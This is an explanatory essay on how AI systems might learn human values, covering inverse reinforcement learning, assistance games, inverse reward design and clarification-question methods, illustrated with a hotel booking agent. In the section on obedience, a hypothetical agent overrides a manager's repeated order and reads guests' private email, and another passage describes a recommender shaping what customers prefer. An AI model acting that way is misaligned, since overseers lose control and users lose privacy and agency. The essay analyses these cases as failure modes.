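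Expert demonstrations seem better suited to learning the norms of a job than to learning human values. Companies train and supervise their support workers to follow those norms, so the workers' behaviour reveals a lot about them. When a worker offers a customer a voucher out of duty, the offer is good evidence of how the company expects workers to treat customers, even though it is misleading evidence of what the worker wants.

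Even so, inferring a reward may be a poor way to learn a norm. The hotel clerk confirmed 80% of bookings. The norm may be to always confirm, and the clerk broke it 20% of the time, or it may be to confirm only when something is unclear. A written policy could settle this in one sentence. Treating the norm as a reward also lets other rewards outweigh it. If confirming is worth 1.39 points more than booking at once, an agent that earns 2 extra points for a shorter call will stop asking for approval. Most people would say that no number of points should outweigh a rule against charging a card without permission.

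Experts also demonstrate their workplace's norms, which may be bad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want norms that everyone affected has agreed to or could not reasonably reject. If a shop tells its workers to hide the refund option, even perfect demonstrations would teach an agent to hide it too, and customers could reasonably reject that norm.

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx shares the view that a utility function leaves out people's reasons, but is more hopeful about learning values. People care about many outcomes that never show in their behaviour. For example, most people have never had to keep a scorpion out of their bedroom, yet we can be confident that a stranger would want to. We infer this from other things the stranger presumably values, such as health.

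The proposal is to have machines make the same inference. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine will help, she will probably value being vaccinated. The inference also runs the other way, from her getting the vaccine to her wanting to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes x,

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The formula for an impact simplifies to

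impact of o on x = (P(x | o) − P(x | not o)) × (V(x) − V(not x)).

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. For a hotel clerk who values the right room at 20 and a wrong one at 0, the impact of confirming is again 0.07 × 20 = 1.4. Now suppose the hotel double-books a room for the first time, and the clerk expects this to reduce the chance of the right room from 90% to 10%. The impact is −0.80 × 20 = −16. An algorithm could therefore predict that the clerk would want to prevent double bookings, even if no recording contains one.

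This prediction depends on the value the algorithm starts from. The clerk who only fears complaints would produce the same recordings, but wouldn't mind a double booking if guests couldn't complain. The algorithm can therefore infer more of someone's values from the first one, but doing so doesn't confirm that the first one was right.

De Font-Reaulx also argues that IRL would wrongly infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This is a real risk, but the mistake isn't inevitable, because an algorithm with a model of how vaccines prevent flu can also explain her choice by a reward for staying healthy.

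The method is most promising for outcomes that would damage almost everything people care about. De Font-Reaulx points out that people's behaviour has never shown how they feel about an unprecedented catastrophe, yet we can easily predict that they would want to avoid it. The method is less useful when basic values conflict. If we know only that someone values both privacy and safety, we can't predict how much privacy they would give up to be safer.

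The two papers also disagree about whether such conflicts always have an answer. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience as evidence that the mind has a common currency of subjective value, which would make every outcome comparable in principle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. Both findings could be true, since a brain that has to act will settle on one option even if the person doesn't judge it to be better.

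### Whose values, and when

Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they read did not say which group of people a system should be aligned with. In practice, developers often pool the judgements of whoever labelled the data. There is a theoretical argument for combining people's preferences, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that every person, and the AI system too, satisfies the axioms of expected utility. If the system must also prefer x to y whenever everyone does, then its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

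U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem doesn't specify which weights to use, and we can't infer them from behaviour. Suppose that 60 of a hotel's guests like being asked to confirm and 40 dislike it. An algorithm gives the question a reward of 1 for each guest in the first group and −2 for each in the second. With equal weights, the total is 60 − 80 = −20, so the agent should stop asking. But behaviour doesn't determine the scale of anyone's reward, so we could just as well halve the numbers for the second group. The total would then be 60 − 40 = 20, and the agent should keep asking.

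Assuming that everyone has the same temperature would fix the scale, but it would also give more influence to people who choose more consistently, even though they may be more careful without caring more about the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that comparing different people's preferences always requires a further moral justification.

Sometimes a company can avoid the comparison by treating each guest differently, but this doesn't work when a choice affects people other than the user. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would favour building it, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most of the people labelling harmful text don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system trained on their majority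 vote will learn to overlook it. It may be better to ask the people the text would harm.

The alternative is for the people affected to negotiate norms for each kind of system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Where negotiation isn't possible, they suggest using the norms people would agree on. This brings back part of the original difficulty, because someone has to infer what people would accept.

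People's values also change. Some changes come from learning, and a system can allow for these by aiming at what a person would want if they were better informed. But when people lower their expectations because they have few options, or deliberately take up a new way of life, it is unclear whether their earlier or later preferences are better informed.

In the discussion of Shah's essay, a reader argued that even an algorithm with unlimited data would face this problem. Shah had imagined observing a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there. The reader objected that someone with different life experiences would have different values, so the observations wouldn't fit one consistent utility function. Shah replied that if this were true, it would be a good reason to think that any attempt to find a person's true utility function must fail. One way around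 the problem is to treat the person's current memories as fixed, but their values may still depend on which arguments they hear next.

A system can cause some of these changes itself. An agent that always recommends the same hotel chain may eventually have customers who prefer that chain, and its learned reward would count this as success. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on satisfying people's expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. Smart and colleagues report that 53% of the papers they read treated values as static, but their annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time, so the figure is rough.

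### What data human values would require

To learn what people value, a developer would need several kinds of information that recordings of experts lack:

- **What people believed and what they could have done.** Without this, an algorithm can't tell a preference for anchovies from a mistake, or a preference for vouchers from a missing button.
- **Their reasons.** Interviews and written explanations could show whether a clerk confirms bookings for the guests' sake or to avoid complaints. People may misreport their reasons, so a developer would have to compare them with what people do in varied conditions.
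- **Answers of "I can't say".** A survey that allows them would reveal which options are incomparable.
- **Judgements made at different times.** These should include judgements made after people have had time to think and better information, and ideally some from before they started using the system.
- **Judgements from everyone affected.** The developer would need to keep these separate, because averaging them hides disagreement.

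Even all of this wouldn't determine how much weight each judgement should get. Suppose a guest thinks, on reflection, that a cheap room is good enough, but regularly books expensive ones. The data would include both the opinion and the bookings, and the developer would still have to decide which represents what the guest values.

### The case for keeping preferences

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent defender of the preference-based approach, proposes three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

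These principles answer some of the objections above. They treat behaviour as only evidence of preferences, so a machine can take into account that a worker lacked a refund button or was following orders. Preferences also need not be selfish or shallow. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, explains that a preference in this sense is whatever a person would choose from a set of options, which isn't the same as what would make them happy. Uncertainty about preferences gives the machine a reason to ask before acting, and cooperative IRL formalises this idea as a game.

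Against the claim that people have no true utility function because their choices are inconsistent, Shah argues that we could in theory rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function under which it is optimal. But this requires a ranking, at least of the best options, and people who find two lives incomparable may not have one. Another participant in the discussion added that "best" is a value judgement, which Shah's reply leaves unexplained.

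Defenders can also ask who would decide what replaces preferences. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a system which only learns from people will copy their oversights, and recommends building in widely accepted principles of rational choice. For example, if a guest prefers hotel A to B, B to C, and C to A, the system should not copy that inconsistency. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and calls for systems that are accurate even when people would prefer flattery. The first proposal is fairly modest, but someone must still choose which of the guest's three preferences to give up. The second gives much more power to whoever defines people's aspirations. Role norms raise the same concern, since a shop that writes the norms for its own support agent may favour itself.

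In practice, the two sides rely on much of the same evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still treat preferences as useful information about people's values, and Russell doesn't claim that every choice reveals a preference accurately. They differ over how a system should use the evidence. Suppose a caller asks a support agent for another customer's address. An agent that maximises preferences would weigh the caller's wishes against the other customer's, and would refuse if it estimated both correctly. An agent that follows the norms of its role would refuse without comparing them, and the transcripts of good support workers would contain many examples of how to refuse such requests.

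## When the human teaches and the system asks

The hotel clerk in the recordings was serving customers, not teaching an agent. A clerk who knows that an agent is learning can help it, for instance by choosing calls that show what matters or by scoring its attempts. The agent can also ask questions.

### A game with one informed player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. At each step, each sees the state of the world and chooses an action, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameters θ describe what the human wants, and only the human knows them. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human.

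In the game, the human and the robot share a reward, so the robot's objective is always to increase the human's reward. If the person wants coffee every morning, the robot learns to bring it to them. A robot that copied the person's reward would instead try to get coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without any extra reward for teaching or learning.

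The robot's best policy depends only on the current state and the probabilities it assigns to θ. This makes the game simpler than most games with hidden information, but still hard to solve. The solution also assumes that the two players agreed beforehand on how to interpret each other's actions, which real people and robots can't do perfectly.

### Why a good expert can be a poor teacher

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. At the start, all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

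An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. The robot can then conclude only that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, so it makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. Suppose that θ is really 0.49:

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
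| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Making one of each is better whenever 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is true for θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who understands the robot will therefore depart from expert behaviour, even though the robot's inference assumes it.

The researchers tested this on a grid where some areas carried more reward than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL to infer the reward, a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features. In the expert demonstration, the human steered straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In the teaching demonstration, the human gave up some reward to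 make the feature totals resemble those the robot would expect from the true θ. In the published example, the teaching path visited both areas of high reward.

Across 500 random settings of the reward, teaching led to significantly better results than expert behaviour on all three measures, including the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for each). Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. If it expected a perfect one, many different rewards predicted the same route, and the human could not signal which was right.

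The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned. A hotel clerk wouldn't have that knowledge but could still help by demonstrating unusual cases. In the recorded calls, a reward for asking questions fits almost as well as a reward for approved bookings. One call in which the customer has already approved and the clerk books without asking would distinguish the two rewards. Teaching reduces the ambiguity about which reward is right, but a company can't get this benefit from old recordings of clerks who weren't trying to teach.

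A robot that interprets every action as ordinary expert behaviour can also leave people unable to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, shape A needs a block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants A and places a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would have done this half the time, so if the robot gave A a probability of b before, it now gives it

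2b / (1 + b).

If b was 0.3, the result is only 0.46, and the robot finishes shape B. It would also have finished shape B if the person had put the block on top, so the person has no way to get shape A. Assuming a more rational expert doesn't help.

The robot can solve this by assuming the person is trying to be understood. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this reasoning reveals the goal in a single step. But a person who wanted B and started at the side out of habit would get A. The researchers acknowledge that others have criticised this sensitivity, but argue that the person at least has some action available for every goal.

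### Orders that look like mistakes

A robot that learns from people's orders has to decide what to do when an order conflicts with what it has inferred they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the robot's model of the human is correct, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants is at least as good as obeying every order, and better if the person sometimes gives the wrong order.

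A robot with a wrong model of what people care about can be too disobedient or too obedient. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

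Suppose the hotel's agent can read guests' private email, and doing so slightly raises its chance of choosing the right room. The agent considers only rewards for right rooms. If a manager orders it not to read the email, it treats the order as a mistake, because none of those rewards makes leaving the email unread the better choice. It would do the same if the manager repeated the order a hundred times. Being uncertain about how much right rooms are worth doesn't help, because none of the rewards it considers includes privacy.

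Milli and colleagues propose a check for features missing from the robot's model. If the model is complete, a maximum-likelihood estimate based on a single order should nearly always agree with that order, since some set of weights will usually make the order the best choice. The robot obeys its first ten orders and records how often an estimate based on each order alone would have agreed with it. If the estimates agree too rarely, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this check, and robots with complete models did as well as before. The check would reveal that something was missing from the hotel agent's model, but not that it was privacy.

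### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward by hand also reveals something about the intended objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the written reward as evidence instead of as a definition. They assume that designers choose a written reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

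P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing),

where β describes how good the designer is at this. If two true rewards would value all behaviour in the tests equally, the written reward can't tell them apart.

Suppose the hotel writes a reward of 20 points for a right room and −1 per turn, and tests it on an agent that can only confirm or book. This reward gives reading private email a value of 0, but any other value would have led to the same test results, because the tested agent could not read email. If an agent that can read email considers values of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, the average is 0, so maximising average reward would lead it to read the email for the 0.4 points it adds through better bookings. The agent has to be cautious to benefit from its uncertainty. If it chooses the action with the best worst case, it does not read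 the email, because reading could lose 9.6 points and not reading changes nothing.

The researchers tested the method on a robot that moved across simulated terrain. The designer wanted it to reach a target quickly and wrote a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. The robot had no label for lava and received each square as a list of 50 numbers.

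A robot that took the written reward literally entered the lava more often than one that treated the reward as evidence and planned for the worst case. The cautious method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed on lava, as the robot preferred a target that both sensors recognised. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only the three familiar terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

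Inverse reward design therefore addresses situations that demonstrations don't cover. But its caution also excludes good things that are new. The robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and the hotel agent might refuse to use a harmless new floor plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. The researchers had not yet tested the method with human designers.

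A designer can supply more evidence by writing several rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. A hotel could write one reward for quiet days and another for busy days, instead of one formula for both.

### Scoring finished conversations

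Experts can also score conversations after they end, including bad ones. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a reward to such scores by ordinary regression. If μᵢ is the discounted total of each feature in conversation i, and vᵢ is its score, they choose the weights θ that

minimise Σ (vᵢ − θ·μᵢ)².

The conversations can come from any policy, even a random one, because the information about the goal comes from the scores.

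Scores can help determine how much the clerk who confirms every booking values a right room. The recordings couldn't show whether this clerk valued it at 200 points, or at 20 while overestimating the risk of a mistake. When scoring a finished call, the clerk already knows whether the room was right, so the overestimated risk doesn't affect the score. If an extra turn lowers the score by 0.1 and a wrong room lowers it by 2, a right room is worth 20 turns. This still depends on the normative assumption that the clerk's scores reflect what the clerk cares about.

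El Asri and colleagues compared their scoring method with standard IRL on small random decision problems. With 300 recordings, a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching did as well as scoring only if the demonstrator acted optimally in about 60% of states. With 500 recordings, that threshold rose to about 80%. Scoring is therefore most useful when a company has many recordings of uneven quality.

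They also tested the method on a spoken dialogue system that schedules appointments. The dialogue scores came from a statistical model fitted to ratings that real users gave after talking to an earlier system. The table compares a hand-written policy with one trained on a reward learned from 1,500 scored dialogues.

| | Hand-written policy | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted user score (out of 10) | 8.27 | 8.45 |
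| Turns per dialogue | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Task completion | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Here, task completion measures how well the appointment suited both sides. The learned policy used nearly two fewer turns but found less suitable appointments. It scored slightly better overall under the scoring model, but both policies were tested only with simulated users, so we don't know whether real users would have liked this trade-off.

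### One frame for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that all these methods can use the same formula. A person chooses an option c from a set C, and each option corresponds to some behaviour of the system, ψ(c). Under Boltzmann rationality,

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options in C. The table applies this to the hotel.

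| Evidence | What the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every way of handling the call | The call as the clerk handled it |
| Comparison | Two replies | The preferred reply |
| Stopping the agent | Stopping it or letting it continue | The call cut short, or the call the agent would have had |
| Praise or criticism | Praising or criticising | What the agent did, or what the person had expected |
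| Written reward | Other rewards the designer could have written | The behaviour it produces in testing |
| Instruction | Other things the person could have said | All behaviour that fits the words |

Because the formula is the same, we can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the recordings leave an agent thinking that its goal is equally likely to be approved bookings or questions. It starts to ask a customer a second, needless question, and a supervisor stops it. The supervisor would do this 73% of the time if the goal is approved bookings, because letting the agent ask would lose one point, but only 27% of the time if the goal is questions, because letting it ask would gain one point. One intervention makes approved bookings 2.7 times as likely as questions, and three make them 20 times as likely.

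The system can also choose which kind of evidence to request. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later for refining the estimate. A person's choice of feedback is also informative. A supervisor who stops a call instead of correcting the agent probably thinks a correction would not be enough.

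The options in this frame are often implicit, so the system may get them wrong, as with the missing refund button. If the supervisor stopped the call because of a fire alarm, the agent would draw a false conclusion about questions. Combining more kinds of evidence doesn't remove this problem, because each kind needs its own assumption about what the person could have done.

### Values stated in words

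People can also state their goals and reasons, which recordings of behaviour leave out. For example, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models explains why they should act in certain ways.

A hotel could write, "Confirm before booking, because guests should agree to a charge before we make it." From this, the agent can learn that the goal is the guest's agreement, so it doesn't need to ask again if the guest has already agreed. The reason also suggests what to do in cases that no clerk has faced. For example, if guests should agree to what the hotel does with their money, they should probably also agree before it reads their email.

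The agent still has to interpret the text. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. The robot could obey by not moving at all, but someone who wanted that would have said so. Similarly, an agent could obey the instruction "Don't book without approval" by never booking anything.

We can work this out with the formula, which averages the reward over all the behaviour that fits an instruction. Suppose the manager could say either "Don't book without approval" or "Do nothing". The first allows the agent to ask and then book, or to do nothing, while the second allows only doing nothing. Whichever behaviour the manager wants is worth 4 points and the other is worth 0. A manager who wants bookings would choose the first instruction 88% of the time, and one who wants nothing done would choose it only 12% of the time. An agent given the first instruction should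 therefore conclude that the manager wants bookings, although the manager didn't say so.

Other questions are harder to settle this way. The system can't tell from the hotel's sentence whether a guest who answers "I suppose so" has agreed, or what to do if asking again would lose the last room. A principle, like a written reward, reflects the situations its authors had in mind. A longer explanation rules out some misreadings but adds more text to interpret. The text is also only evidence of what its authors endorse.

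### Weighing a question against its cost

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help players build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant can't see the player's plan and has to infer it from what the player builds. With a simulated player, it reduced the player's building actions from about 200 to 158, while the finished share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real players took, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

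The assistant could learn from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. To train it, the researchers needed a model of how people build towards a known goal, which they based on imitation learning. They therefore used demonstrations to predict the player's actions, and the assistant inferred the goal separately for each house.

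Language-model assistants face a further difficulty, because nobody can list all the goals a user might have. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, and later rules out dairy. Their system, GOOD, uses a language model to keep a list of possible goals in plain English, adding new ones, removing unlikely ones and ranking the rest. In shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated users, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that worked directly from the conversation, according to a language-model judge.

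In a smaller test of 30 multiple-choice questions, GOOD's ranking method always found the right answer when it was among the candidates. When a language model had to generate the candidates, the method was right only 33% of the time, about the same as simpler methods. A system that asks users about its candidate goals may therefore still miss a goal it never proposed, as with the agent that had no concept of privacy.

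*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses when an assistive agent should ask the user a question. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to simulate what the user might want and how they would answer. The agent asks only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the effort of asking and answering.

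Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a guest wants a double room rather than a twin. Booking the right room is worth 20 points, booking the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 point. Booking a double at once is worth 0.90 × 20 = 18 on average, and asking first is worth 20 − 1 = 19, so the agent should ask. If it is 97% sure, booking at once is worth 19.4, so it should book. If the guest can correct a wrong booking with effort worth 2 points, booking at once is worth 19.8 even at 90%, so the agent should again book. The clerk's recordings gave only a fixed preference for confirming, whereas this calculation shows when confirming is worthwhile.

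In a simulated household task, an assistant had to prepare meals to suit a user's hidden preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model that researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a second task, with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models set to use more effort rarely asked for clarification, and their answers didn't consistently improve.

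REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and it too was tested with simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step. The method also treats a question only as a way to get information. An airline that requires an explicit yes before changing a booking wants the customer's consent, even if the agent is already sure the customer would agree. An agent that asked only when the answer might change its decision would skip that question, unless its designers added consent to the reward or required it with a rule.
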